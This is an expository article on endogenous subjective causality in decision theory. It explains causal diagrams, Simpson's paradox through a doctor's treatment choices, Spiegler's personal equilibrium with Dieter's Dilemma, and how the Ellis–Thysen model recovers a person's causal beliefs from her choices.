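# Endogenous subjective causality: how choices shape the data behind beliefs, and the biases this can explain

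## Causal diagrams and what a decision-maker infers from data

Endogenous subjective causality is a topic in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose. It concerns someone who learns what her actions do from records of what happened when she acted, and who interprets those records using her own beliefs about what causes what. The causality is subjective because these beliefs are hers and may be wrong. The records are endogenous, meaning generated within the system being studied, because her earlier choices helped produce them. If her beliefs are wrong, her choices can create correlations that she mistakes for causal effects, and these then influence her later choices.

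Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. More years of the same data will not correct the firm's belief, because it needs to observe a December without advertising and never will as long as it runs the campaign every year.

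The causal diagram, the main tool in the theory of such mistakes, comes from computer science and statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it in the 1980s, and psychologists began using it around 2000. Economists adopted it later. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, used causal diagrams to describe a person who fits a mistaken causal model to long-run data, including data on what earlier decision-makers did. The economists Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen built the model of endogenous subjective causality on this work, and the medical example below is theirs.

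### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside may change Y, even if everything else stays fixed. The arrow doesn't show whether X raises or lowers Y, or by how much; that has to come from data. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, which is why the diagram is formally called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Most of the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct effect.

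*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses an agricultural example from the statistician William Cochran that has most of the features relevant here. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so grow more oats. The eelworm population after treatment is a *mediator*, a variable that carries the effect of the action to the outcome. An experimenter would like to fumigate plots at random, but the farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, based on last year's eelworm population. Because last year's population also affects this year's, it is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and something the action affects. This confounding biases a simple comparison of fumigated and unfumigated plots, no matter how many plots are compared. In the December case, the season is the confounder because it both prompts the advertising and brings in shoppers.

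A person's subjective causal model is the causal diagram she believes is true. It is misspecified if it omits or misplaces a real relationship.

### Seeing and doing

How well oats grew on the plots that farmers fumigated is a different question from how well oats would grow on a plot if somebody fumigated it regardless of its history. The usual notation for the second is do(*a*), which means that the action is set to *a* from outside, whereas conditioning on *a* means only that one observed *a*. To turn the diagram without intervention into the diagram under do(*a*), one erases every arrow that points into the action, fixes the action at *a* and leaves the rest alone. Pearl calls this graph surgery. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that a draft lottery performs the same operation in real life. It removes the influence that family background ordinarily has on who serves, so economists can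 measure the effects of military service.

A person who has a diagram and a dataset can predict the result of an intervention with one formula. Number the variables, with 0 for the action. Let *q* stand for the data, that is, for how often each combination of values occurs, let *R* be her diagram, and let *R*(*j*) be the direct causes of variable *j* in it. Then

$$q_R(x \mid do(a)) = \prod_{j \neq 0} q\big(x_j \mid x_{R(j)}\big), \qquad \text{with } x_0 = a.$$

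For each variable except the action, she looks up how often it took the value *x*<sub>j</sub> when its direct causes had the values in question. She multiplies these frequencies to get her predicted probability for the whole combination of values. To predict the outcome alone, she adds up the products over all the values the other variables might take. The product includes no frequency for the action, because an intervention overrides whatever normally determines it.

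Every number in this calculation is a true frequency from the data, and she remembers the data and does the arithmetic correctly. Errors can come only from which frequencies she uses, which the diagram determines.

People reason this way up to a point. In the first two of four experiments by the psychologists Hagmayer and Sloman, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the bare statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated their own choices much as they treated interventions. But people reason less accurately within a given diagram than the formula assumes. If a cause works only through a mediator, it should no longer matter once the mediator is fixed, yet in studies that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people still give it some weight. Their judgments generally move in the right direction but not far enough. The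 formula is best read as an idealisation that isolates one mistake, using the wrong diagram, by assuming people make no others.

### Eighty patients and two diagrams

A doctor has to choose between two treatments, *a* and *b*, for patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. She has records of 80 earlier patients, 40 on each treatment. The records cover two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, plaque and tangles, and whether the patient ended up healthy. Treatment *a* nearly always prevents plaque and treatment *b* nearly always leads to it, so the table omits plaque because it can be inferred from the treatment in nearly every case.

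| Treatment | Tangles | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (almost never plaque) | absent | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| *a* (almost never plaque) | present | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| *b* (almost always plaque) | absent | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| *b* (almost always plaque) | present | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Overall, 20 of the 40 patients on *a* were healthy, compared with 16 of the 40 on *b*. Yet *b* did better by ten percentage points both among patients without tangles and among patients with them. Treatment *a* did better overall only because most of its patients had no tangles.

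Suppose the doctor thinks that treatment causes tangles. In her diagram, arrows run from treatment to tangles and plaque, from tangles to plaque, and from both deposits to health. If she prescribes *a*, she expects tangles to be as common as they were among the 40 past patients on *a*, of whom 30 had no tangles and 10 did. The plaque factor in the formula is close to one for "no plaque", so she weights the 60% by three quarters and the 20% by one quarter. For *b*, the weights are reversed.

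Suppose instead she thinks that the tangles preceded treatment and influenced which treatment each past patient received. The arrow between tangles and treatment reverses and the others stay the same, which makes tangles a confounder. Prescribing *a* to a new patient cannot change whether he has tangles, so the right weight is their frequency among all 80 patients, which is one half.

| What the doctor believes | Predicted healthy under *a* | Predicted healthy under *b* |
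|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects tangles | ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5 | ¼ × 0.7 + ¾ × 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Tangles affected past treatment | ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 | ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5 |

So from the same 80 records, she prescribes *a* with the first belief and *b* with the second. The disagreement may depend only on when someone measured the tangles.

Having 80,000 records would not help either, because any dataset fits the doctor's two candidate diagrams equally well. Two diagrams imply the same statistical associations if they link the same pairs of variables and agree on which variables have two direct causes with no arrow between them. The doctor's diagrams meet both conditions, since they differ only in the direction of one arrow and neither has a variable with two unlinked direct causes.

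Statisticians call the pattern in the table Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, illustrates it with the same counts for a drug, the patient's gender and recovery. Men recover more often and are also more likely to take the drug, so one should compare patients of the same gender and, on that comparison, reject the drug. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had shown in 1981 that the opposite decision can be right for the same numbers if the third variable plays a different role. If that variable is blood pressure, which the drug changes, comparing only patients with equal blood pressure hides part of the drug's effect, so one should use the combined figures.

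Adjusting for variables that come before the treatment and ignoring those that come after is not a reliable rule for such cases. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) gives diagrams in which a variable can precede the treatment and still be the wrong one to adjust for, because unobserved causes link it separately to the treatment and to the outcome. The choice should depend on whether adjusting for the variable blocks every non-causal route between treatment and outcome, which is determined by the arrows in the diagram.

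### Perfect diagrams

Both of the doctor's diagrams are *perfect*, which means that any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. (The mnemonic is "all parents are married.") This condition limits how wrong a person can be. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler considers an agent who observes one variable and uses a diagram to estimate the others. Spiegler proves that the estimates are correct on average, whatever the true distribution, if and only if the diagram is perfect.

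His example of an imperfect diagram comes from monetary policy. People believe that the central bank's action and the level of output both cause inflation and are independent of each other. In fact, the bank's action affects output through surprise inflation. Because people ignore the correlation between these two supposed causes, a central bank can keep them underestimating inflation year after year. If they believed instead that the action affects inflation and inflation affects output, they might still be wrong about the economy, but nobody could bias their average forecast.

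The example of the 80 patients shows how large the remaining errors can be. Suppose a doctor thinks that treatment affects tangles, that tangles affect health, and that plaque is irrelevant. Her diagram is a chain, so it is perfect. In the records, 25 of the 40 patients without tangles were healthy (62.5%), as were 11 of the 40 with tangles (27.5%). She predicts ¾ × 0.625 + ¼ × 0.275 ≈ 0.54 for *a*, and ¼ × 0.625 + ¾ × 0.275 ≈ 0.36 for *b*. If treatment affects both deposits, the true figures are 0.5 and 0.4, so she predicts nearly twice the true advantage of *a*. Yet her two predictions average 0.45, which matches the share of patients who were healthy (36 of 80), so comparing her average forecast with the average result would not reveal the error.

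Most economic work on mistaken causal models assumes perfect diagrams. This is a generous assumption about people's competence, and it means that any errors such a model produces do not depend on forecasts that are wrong on average.

### From predictions to choices

The last step is to turn predictions into behaviour. A *random choice rule* gives the probability that a person chooses each action from each set of options. The rule uses probabilities because people faced repeatedly with the same options do not always choose the same one, and because an observer usually sees only how often they chose each.

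The rule in the Ellis–Thysen model is *logit choice*. The person works out the utility she expects from each action, using her diagram and the formula above, and then chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. If *U*(*a*) is the predicted expected utility of *a* and *S* is the set of options, then

$$\rho(a, S) = \frac{e^{U(a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{U(b)}}.$$

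We can think of her as adding a random disturbance to the value of each option on each occasion and choosing the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like shape, this procedure yields the logit formula exactly.

Suppose the doctor assigns a utility of 10 to a healthy patient and 0 to a diseased one. If she thinks that treatment affects tangles, her expected utilities are 5 for *a* and 4 for *b*, and she prescribes *a* to about 73% of her patients. If she thinks that tangles affected past treatment, she prescribes it to about 27%. Raising the utility of a healthy patient to 30 changes these figures to 95% and 5%. Larger utilities make her follow her beliefs more closely, but no finite utility makes her drop an action altogether. Besides being realistic, this ensures that she has data on every action, which the formula requires.

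So far, the 80 records have come from elsewhere, unaffected by the doctor's choices. Now suppose they are records of her own patients. She is the doctor who attends only to tangles, and she has come to prescribe *a* nine times out of ten, so 72 of the 80 patients receive *a* and 8 receive *b*. Each treatment works as before. Most of her patients with tangles are now on *a*, and they do worse than patients with tangles on *b*, so tangles look more dangerous to her than they did. Since she associates *b* with tangles, her prediction for *b* falls from 0.36 to 0.32, while the true figure is still 0.4. Prescribing *b* less has therefore made it look worse to her. Because her prescriptions shape the data and the data shape what she prescribes next, the next question is where this process settles and whether it must favour the better treatment.

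## Personal equilibrium: when choices produce the data that justify them

The doctor who attends only to tangles will see in her records that treatment *a* looks between 17.5 and 20 percentage points better than *b*, whatever share of her patients she gives it to. If she always picks the treatment that looks better, she soon ends up prescribing *a* to everyone. Her mistake does no harm if the treatments do affect both kinds of deposit, because *a* is then the better treatment. Other mistakes of the same kind lead people to settle on a worse action, and some prevent them from settling on a single action.

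Spiegler calls a resting point of this process a *personal equilibrium*. It has two conditions, which must hold together:

1. The frequencies with which the person takes each action, combined with the way the world responds to each action, produce the data.
2. When she fits her causal diagram to those data, every action that she takes with positive frequency looks at least as good as any alternative.

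In symbols, let *p*(*a*) be the frequency of action *a*, and let *p* be the complete data that result from these frequencies. Let *u*(*a*, *x*) be her utility from action *a* and consequences *x*. Her predicted expected utility is

$$U(a; p) = \sum_x p_R(x \mid do(a))\, u(a, x),$$

and *p* is a personal equilibrium if *p*(*a*) > 0 only for actions that maximise *U*(*a*; *p*).

Unusually, *U* depends on *p*. In an ordinary decision problem, a person can work out what an action is worth without knowing how often she takes it. If her diagram is wrong, she may not be able to, because some of the frequencies in the formula are averages over days or patients for which she took different actions. Changing how often she takes each action changes these averages and therefore the apparent value of each action.

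A personal equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, meaning an input that a procedure returns unchanged. The procedure starts from a set of choice frequencies, generates the data they would produce, fits the diagram to those data and finds the action that looks best. If several actions tie for best, the procedure can return any mixture of them, and the starting frequencies only have to match one of those mixtures.

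The mathematics is the same whether the data are a person's own or come from many earlier people who each faced the same problem once. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) assumes the second case.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use the term "personal equilibrium" for a different concept in their 2006 theory of reference-dependent preferences. There, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to what they expected. A shopper who expects to come home with new shoes feels a loss if she doesn't buy them, so expecting to buy them can make buying worthwhile. Her expectations are correct and change how much she enjoys the outcome, whereas Spiegler's decision-maker has fixed tastes and wrong beliefs. Spiegler took the term from that literature, but Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the two concepts are formally unrelated. They also class Spiegler's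 concept as a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium, which allows for any kind of wrong model, not only wrong diagrams.

### Dieter's Dilemma

In Spiegler's standard example, a person can take a dietary supplement. She cares about a disease, which she has on half of all days whether or not she takes the supplement. The disease has a harmless symptom, an abnormal level of some chemical in the blood, which the supplement hides. The true diagram is supplement → symptom ← disease, but she believes supplement → symptom → disease, mistaking the symptom for a cause of the disease.

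Let *r* be the share of days on which she takes the supplement. There are four kinds of day:

| Supplement | Disease | Symptom | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | present | no | *r*/2 |
| taken | absent | no | *r*/2 |
| not taken | present | yes | (1 − *r*)/2 |
| not taken | absent | no | (1 − *r*)/2 |

Her diagram is a chain, so she needs two facts from these data: how the supplement affects the symptom, and how common the disease is with and without the symptom.

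She gets the first one right. The symptom never appears on days with the supplement and appears on half of the days without it.

The second is where *r* comes in. Every day with the symptom is a day with the disease. The days without the symptom make up *r*/2 + *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2 of the total, and she has the disease on *r*/2 of the total. So among symptom-free days, the disease has frequency

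$$\frac{r/2}{(1+r)/2} = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

She now combines the two. If she takes the supplement, she expects no symptom, and so predicts the disease with probability *r*/(1 + *r*). If she doesn't take it, she expects the symptom half the time, and predicts

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r} = \frac{1+2r}{2(1+r)}.$$

The difference is the reduction in risk that she attributes to the supplement:

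$$\frac{1+2r}{2(1+r)} - \frac{2r}{2(1+r)} = \frac{1}{2(1+r)}.$$

The true reduction is zero for every *r*, but the perceived reduction falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as she goes from almost never taking the supplement to almost always taking it.

| Share of days with supplement | Predicted risk with it | Predicted risk without it | Perceived reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
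| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3/4 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Suppose that, counting money and side effects, taking the supplement is a third as bad for her as a day of the disease. She is indifferent when the perceived reduction, 1/(2(1 + *r*)), equals 1/3, which gives *r* = 1/2. In equilibrium she takes the supplement every other day, even though it is useless.

For a general cost *k*, measured as a fraction of the disease's harm, the same equation gives *r* = (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*). Spiegler (2017) derives this formula for the Dilemma in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*. The share *r* is strictly between 0 and 1 only if *k* is between 1/4 and 1/2. She never takes the supplement if *k* is above that range, and takes it every day if *k* is below it.

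The working version of the 2016 article uses the same algebra in an example about fiscal policy. A government believes that public debt slows growth, when in fact slow growth causes debt. Austerity keeps debt low but doesn't affect growth, just as the supplement hides the symptom but doesn't affect the disease. Spiegler finds that the government must alternate between austerity and expansion if it values growth at between 2 and 4 times the cost of austerity. These limits are the same as for the supplement, since multiples of 2 and 4 correspond to costs of 1/2 and 1/4.

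Her diagram is perfect in the sense defined earlier, so her forecasts are right on average. When she takes the supplement every other day, she predicts a risk of one third on half the days and two thirds on the other half, which averages to the true one half. As *r* approaches either extreme, her forecast for her usual choice becomes accurate, and nearly all the error is in her forecast for the choice she rarely makes. Someone who takes the supplement almost daily correctly believes that she has the disease on half of those days, but wrongly believes that she would have it on three quarters of them without the supplement.

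She could discover this by counting. In 100 days at equilibrium, she has the disease on 25 of the 50 days with the supplement and 25 of the 50 without it. The model assumes that she never makes this comparison. Ambuehl and colleagues state that she follows her causal model dogmatically. Spiegler offers two reasons why someone might do so. Her diagram leads her to look at some correlations and not others, and she may have no data on the supplement and the disease together, so she has to use the symptom as a substitute.

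Spiegler works out this second possibility in detail. Suppose every record includes the symptom but lacks an entry for either the supplement or the disease. To complete the table, she fills in each missing disease entry at random, using the frequency of the disease among records with the same symptom reading, and does the same for missing supplement entries. The finished table has exactly the pattern her chain implies. A person could thus come to believe supplement → symptom → disease without any prior theory, just by filling gaps in a way that looks sensible. This seems to me the more persuasive of the two defences, although it applies only where nobody recorded the supplement and the disease together.

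### Why she may have to mix

If the supplement's cost is 1/3, neither never taking it nor taking it every day can last. Someone who never takes it perceives a benefit of 1/2, which exceeds the cost, so she wants to start. Someone who takes it every day perceives a benefit of only 1/4, so she wants to stop. A rational person with a correct model never has this problem, because some single action is always at least as good for her as the rest.

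Spiegler proves that a personal equilibrium always exists if mixtures are allowed. For example, suppose there are two actions, and the first looks better than the second when the decision maker rarely takes it and worse when she usually does. Its perceived advantage must then be zero at some mixture in between, and that mixture is an equilibrium.

At *r* = 1/2 she is indifferent between taking the supplement daily and not at all, so her preferences don't determine the mixture. The frequency is one half because any other frequency would produce data that make her prefer one option. She doesn't need to toss a coin each morning. If the data come from a population, half the people could take the supplement every day and half never.

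The definition of personal equilibrium specifies where a person's behavior can settle, but not how she adjusts it, so whether she would reach the equilibrium depends on how she uses her records. If she considers all the days she has recorded, she will take the supplement when she has taken it on less than half of them and stop when she has taken it on more than half, so the share of days on which she takes it converges to one half. If she reconsidered once a year, looking only at the previous year, she would alternate between taking it every day and hardly ever taking it.

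### Trembles

If she never takes the supplement or always takes it, some of the frequencies she needs don't exist. If she has never taken it, she can't look up how often the symptom appears on days when she does. If she takes it every day, she never sees the symptom, so she has no record of how often the disease accompanies it.

Spiegler deals with this by adding small mistakes, or *trembles*, a device from game theory. The person takes every action with at least some tiny probability, and the world responds to each action as it always did. In the formal definition, she may take an action with probability greater than ε only if it maximises her predicted utility. A personal equilibrium is the limit of such behaviour as ε shrinks to zero. (Ellis and Thysen's logit choice does the same job.)

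Trembles change the equilibrium. Suppose a supplement has a low cost of 1/10. Without trembles, a person who had never tried it could believe that it leaves the symptom unchanged, and none of her records would contradict her. Never taking it would then be an equilibrium. With trembles, she occasionally takes it by accident and learns that it hides the symptom. Her diagram makes the supplement appear to prevent the disease, so she starts taking it daily. The only equilibrium left is *r* = 1. The extra evidence makes her worse off because she can only misuse the true fact she learns.

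Trembles remove false beliefs that survive only because evidence is missing, which are the ones self-confirming equilibrium allows, but not beliefs that rest on misread evidence. The doctor who prescribes *a* to everyone needs a few stray patients on *b* to find out that three quarters of patients on *b* have tangles. But almost all her evidence on how tangles affect health still comes from patients on *a*, so her prediction for *b* falls to 30%, from 32% when nine in ten patients received *a*, and stays 10 points too low however small the trembles become.

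### Feedback that dampens and feedback that reinforces

In Dieter's Dilemma, the feedback between beliefs and choices dampens the behaviour that a false belief produces, rather than reinforcing it. The more often the person takes the supplement, the more diseased days pass without the symptom, so the absence of the symptom becomes less reassuring and the supplement looks less useful. If she had formed her beliefs from records made before she ever took the supplement, and never updated them, she would have put its benefit at 1/2 and taken it every day instead of every other day.

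It doesn't rid her of the mistaken belief, though. Ambuehl and colleagues, who describe the example in words, write that someone who always takes the supplement observes no correlation between symptom and disease and infers that the supplement is ineffective. That is too strong for the version worked out above. With trembles, symptom and disease are still perfectly associated on the rare days without the supplement, and the perceived benefit never falls below 1/4.

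The same review notes that she takes the supplement less often if the symptom is a less reliable sign of the disease. Suppose that on days without the supplement the symptom accompanies the disease with probability *q* (*q* = 1 in the original example). Repeating the derivation gives a perceived reduction of *q*/(4 − 2*q*(1 − *r*)). At a cost of 1/3, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.9 reduces her equilibrium use from 50% of days to about 28%, and at *q* = 0.8 she never takes the supplement.

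The feedback does reinforce behaviour with other diagrams. Spiegler recasts an argument by the economist Thomas Sargent about a central bank that leaves the public's expectations out of its causal model. Inflation actually lowers unemployment only if it exceeds what the public expected, and the public correctly anticipates the bank's policy. The bank thinks that any inflation lowers unemployment, and it dislikes inflation and unemployment in proportion to their squares.

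Suppose unemployment is 5% when nobody is surprised by inflation, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The bank has been aiming for zero inflation, but inflation fluctuates a little by accident, and the bank sees that each extra point goes with a point less unemployment. It concludes that the best compromise is 2.5% inflation, which would bring unemployment down to 2.5%. But once it adopts that policy, the public expects 2.5% inflation and unemployment returns to 5%. The new data still show a point-for-point trade-off, now starting from 5% unemployment at 2.5% inflation, so the bank raises its aim to 3.75%. Each increase makes another look necessary until the bank settles at 5% inflation, with the same 5% unemployment it could have had with no inflation. This equilibrium involves no mixing.

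A single problem can contain both kinds of feedback. Let treatment *a* have side effects, so that the doctor thinks it worth prescribing only if it raises a patient's chance of health by at least 18 percentage points. Since it really raises the chance by 10, she ought to prescribe *b* to everybody. The advantage that she perceives depends on her own prescribing:

| Share of patients on *a* | Perceived advantage of *a* (percentage points) |
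|---|---|
| almost 0 | 20 |
| 1/4 | 18 |
| 1/2 | 17.5 |
| 3/4 | 18 |
| almost 1 | 20 |

She has three personal equilibria: prescribing *a* to a quarter of her patients, to three quarters, or to all of them. The middle one is unstable. If she drifts above three quarters, *a* looks better than 18 points and she moves towards prescribing it to everyone. If she drifts below, she moves down to one quarter. Two doctors with the same training, the same beliefs about causes and the same kind of patients could therefore prescribe very differently just because they started differently, and each doctor's records would support her choice. Prescribing *b* to everybody, the right policy, is not an equilibrium. Spiegler notes that the fiscal example can also have multiple equilibria if the government has other preferences.

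### When there is no loop

Some wrong diagrams produce no feedback, meaning that the consequences a person predicts for each action do not depend on how often she takes it. Spiegler calls this *consequentialist rationality*. The person then has an ordinary decision problem and can choose the action with the highest predicted utility.

Ambuehl and colleagues give the condition under which this holds. Each variable that the person does not regard as a direct consequence of her action must be independent of that action in the true diagram, given the causes she does recognise for the variable. Dieter's Dilemma violates this condition. The person thinks that only the symptom causes the disease, but among symptom-free days, the disease is present on half of those with the supplement and on none of those without it. The disease frequency she observes on symptom-free days is therefore an average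 of these two rates, with weights set by *r*.

A buyer who bids for an object of unknown quality meets the condition, although she is mistaken. Spiegler adapts this case from a well-known experiment on bargaining. The seller knows what the object is worth to him and accepts any bid at least that high. The buyer knows how often sellers accept each bid but overlooks that those who accept a low bid tend to have poor objects.

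Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the object is always worth 30 more to the buyer. If she bids *b*, she wins with probability *b*/100, and the objects she wins are worth *b*/2 + 30 to her on average. Her best bid is 30. Because she ignores the connection between price and quality, she expects any object she wins to be worth 50 + 30 = 80, and she bids 40. She will keep bidding 40, since her bids don't change the average value of all objects or the sellers' acceptance behaviour. If she estimated quality only from the objects she had bought, her bids would determine the sample, and so would again shape the beliefs that justify them.

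Adding a superfluous arrow is even safer. A person who suspects that the supplement affects the disease directly will compare the disease rate on days with and without it. She finds that both rates are one half, whatever the value of *r*, and stops buying it. As Spiegler observes, this protection requires plenty of data, because the two rates may differ by chance in a small sample.

If a diagram fails the condition, the numbers might still cancel, leaving her predictions unchanged as her behaviour changes. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Juan Carlos Carbajal and John Nachbar proved in 2025 that whenever consequentialist rationality fails, the feedback arises for all but a measure-zero set of the distributions consistent with the true diagram. Roughly speaking, a distribution picked at random would have no chance of being an exception. In the Dilemma with an unreliable symptom, the perceived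 benefit depends on *r* for every value of *q* except *q* = 0, where the symptom never appears.

The theorem concerns whether the feedback exists, not how large it is. In the Dilemma, the perceived benefit halves as the person goes from one extreme to the other. For the doctor, the perceived advantage of *a* changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, which matters only if she is close to indifferent.

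## The endogenous subjective causality model and how choices reveal it

Spiegler starts from a person's causal diagram and works out how she will behave. An outsider often has the reverse problem of working out the diagram from her behavior. A drug company, for example, can see how often a doctor prescribes its treatment and would like to infer what she thinks causes Alzheimer's disease. Evidence that the drug clears plaque should persuade a doctor who thinks that plaque causes the disease, but it won't persuade one who thinks that only tangles do, even if she is wrong.

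*Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2021) shows how to infer such beliefs from choices and how to test whether a mistaken diagram could explain those choices. Economists who infer tastes from choices usually assume that the chooser and the observer agree about what each option does. In this paper, the observer knows what the options do, but the chooser may not.

The definitions and theorem numbers here come from the paper's December 2022 version. The original version dealt mainly with people who learn from data they generate themselves, while the 2022 version starts with data from any source and treats self-generated data as a special case. Ellis and Thysen revised the paper again in March 2025. In November 2026, Ellis's page on RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, still listed it only as a working paper.

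### The representation

An action in this model is a lottery over all the other variables. For treatment *a*, *a*(*y*) is the probability that combination *y* of plaque, tangles and health follows. The observer knows these probabilities, while the doctor has to learn them. Every combination has positive probability under every action.

The doctor chooses from a menu *S*, a finite set of actions, and ρ(*a*, *S*) is the share of her patients to whom she gives *a*. Her dataset combines this share with the lottery:

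$$\rho^S(a, y) = \rho(a, S)\, a(y).$$

In the earlier table, 18 of the 40 patients on *a* (45%) were healthy and had no tangles. If she gives *a* to 90% of her patients, healthy patients on *a* without tangles make up 0.9 × 0.45 = 40.5% of her records.

She fits her diagram *R* to this dataset and predicts the result of each action with the formula for interventions. She cares about one variable, the outcome, with index *n*\*, and her utility *u* rises with it. Her choices follow the logit rule:

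$$\rho(a,S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_x u(x_{n^*})\, \rho^S_R(x \mid do(a))\right)}{\sum_{b \in S} \exp\left(\sum_x u(x_{n^*})\, \rho^S_R(x \mid do(b))\right)}.$$

A random choice rule has an *endogenous subjective causality representation*, or Endogenous SCR, if a single diagram, outcome and utility function satisfy this equation in every menu. The diagram must be perfect, contain no confounders and include a chain of arrows from the action to the outcome. The agent's beliefs about what causes what therefore stay the same even when the dataset changes from menu to menu.

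Choice frequencies appear on both sides of the equation, on the left as behaviour and on the right as data. The equation therefore describes a personal equilibrium in which logit choice replaces exact maximisation. For example, suppose the doctor who attends only to tangles values a healthy patient at 10 and a diseased one at 0. From records with equal numbers on each treatment, she predicts an advantage of 17.5 percentage points for *a*, so she prescribes it to 85% of her patients. From records with that split, she predicts an advantage of 18.6 points, so she prescribes *a* slightly more often, and her rate settles just under 87%. With correct beliefs, she would prescribe it to 73%.

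An equilibrium always exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous procedure for turning one list of shares into another leaves at least one list unchanged. For two treatments, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the share of patients on *a* in the doctor's current records, and the vertical axis is the share she would choose after studying them. The curve starts above zero and ends below one, so if it has no jumps, it must cross the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Logit choice prevents jumps because a small change in predicted utility changes the shares only slightly, whereas someone who always takes the better-looking action switches abruptly.

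The curve may cross the diagonal more than once if large stakes make it steep. In one example, a doctor who judges treatments by plaque can settle at any of three very different frequencies. Ellis and Thysen do not restrict which equilibrium occurs, so for such a menu the model narrows her behaviour to a few possible frequencies but does not predict which one.

Ellis and Thysen make choice random partly to keep every action in the records and partly to avoid the problem in Dieter's Dilemma, where no single action could last. The exponential function matters less, and they note that any other positive, strictly increasing function would work.

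The model excludes confounders for a different reason. One of the two doctors introduced at the start thought that tangles had influenced which treatment past patients received. She could reasonably suspect this of somebody else's records, but in her own records it would mean that something she never observed had affected what she prescribed. Ellis and Thysen therefore allow confounders when the data come from elsewhere and exclude them when the person generates the data herself.

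### Recovering the diagram

Under the prediction formula, if a variable is statistically unrelated to its supposed causes, the person estimates their effect on it as zero. An observer can therefore recover the person's diagram by breaking one link at a time and checking whether the person still prefers one action to another.

Suppose that half the patients on each treatment develop plaque, and that within each group plaque is unrelated to tangles and to health. Treatment *a* leaves 80% of patients healthy and *b* leaves 30%. A doctor who thinks that treatment works only through plaque finds as many healthy patients with plaque as without it, so she concludes that plaque makes no difference. She predicts that either treatment will leave 55% of patients healthy, and gives each to half of her patients. A doctor who compared recovery rates directly, with the same utility of 10, would prescribe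 *a* to more than 99% of patients.

If the doctor splits her patients equally in every menu where plaque is unrelated to everything else, then every causal chain in her diagram must include plaque. Ellis and Thysen call a set of variables *A* a *separator* if the person chooses all available actions equally often whenever the variables in *A* are independent of all the others in her data.

Because her choices shape her data, the observer can't simply give her a dataset in which plaque is unrelated to everything. He has to find treatments that keep plaque unrelated to everything no matter how often she picks each one. The two treatments above do this because plaque is equally common under both.

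A *minimal active path* is a chain of arrows from the action to the outcome that you can't shorten by leaving out variables. If a doctor thinks that treatment affects tangles and plaque, that tangles affect plaque, and that both affect health, then her diagram contains the chain treatment → tangles → plaque → health. This chain is not minimal, because her diagram also contains treatment → plaque → health. Ellis and Thysen prove that a set is a separator exactly when every minimal active path from the action to the outcome passes through it. The table applies this result to six possible beliefs and omits treatment and health, which are always separators.

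| How the doctor thinks treatment affects health | Minimal active paths | Smallest separators |
|---|---|---|
| Only through plaque | treatment → plaque → health | {plaque} |
| Only through tangles | treatment → tangles → health | {tangles} |
| Through each of them | treatment → plaque → health; treatment → tangles → health | {plaque, tangles} |
| Through plaque, which causes tangles | treatment → plaque → tangles → health | {plaque}, {tangles} |
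| Through tangles, which cause plaque | treatment → tangles → plaque → health | {plaque}, {tangles} |
| Directly | treatment → health | none |

Separators distinguish all of these beliefs from one another, except the two long chains, which contain the same variables in a different order. To find the order, the observer checks which variables are *adjacent*. Two variables in a chain are adjacent if making them independent is enough to make the person indifferent, provided that the chain's variables are also unrelated to any variables outside it.

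For example, suppose half the patients on each treatment get the disease, regardless of plaque. Treatment *a* leads to plaque in 20% of patients and treatment *b* in 80%. Tangles appear in patients who have both plaque and the disease, and in almost nobody else. A doctor who believes in the causal chain treatment → tangles → plaque → health sees that plaque and health are unrelated, so she is indifferent between the treatments.

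A doctor who believes the causal chain is treatment → plaque → tangles → health never looks at the relation between plaque and health. She finds that half of her patients with plaque have tangles and practically none of the others do. If she has given each treatment equally often, she finds that everyone with tangles is diseased, as are a third of those without. She predicts disease in 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 40% of patients on *a*, and in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 60% of patients on *b*. She therefore prescribes *a* more often, although the treatments are equally good, which reveals that plaque is not adjacent to health in her diagram.

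If there are several paths, the observer looks for the smallest sets of variables that include at least one member of every separator. For the doctor who thinks treatment works through each deposit, these sets are {treatment, plaque, health} and {treatment, tangles, health}. Ordering each set by adjacency gives a minimal active path. The observer needn't know beforehand which variable the doctor cares about, because the outcome always comes last and so is adjacent to only one other variable in each set.

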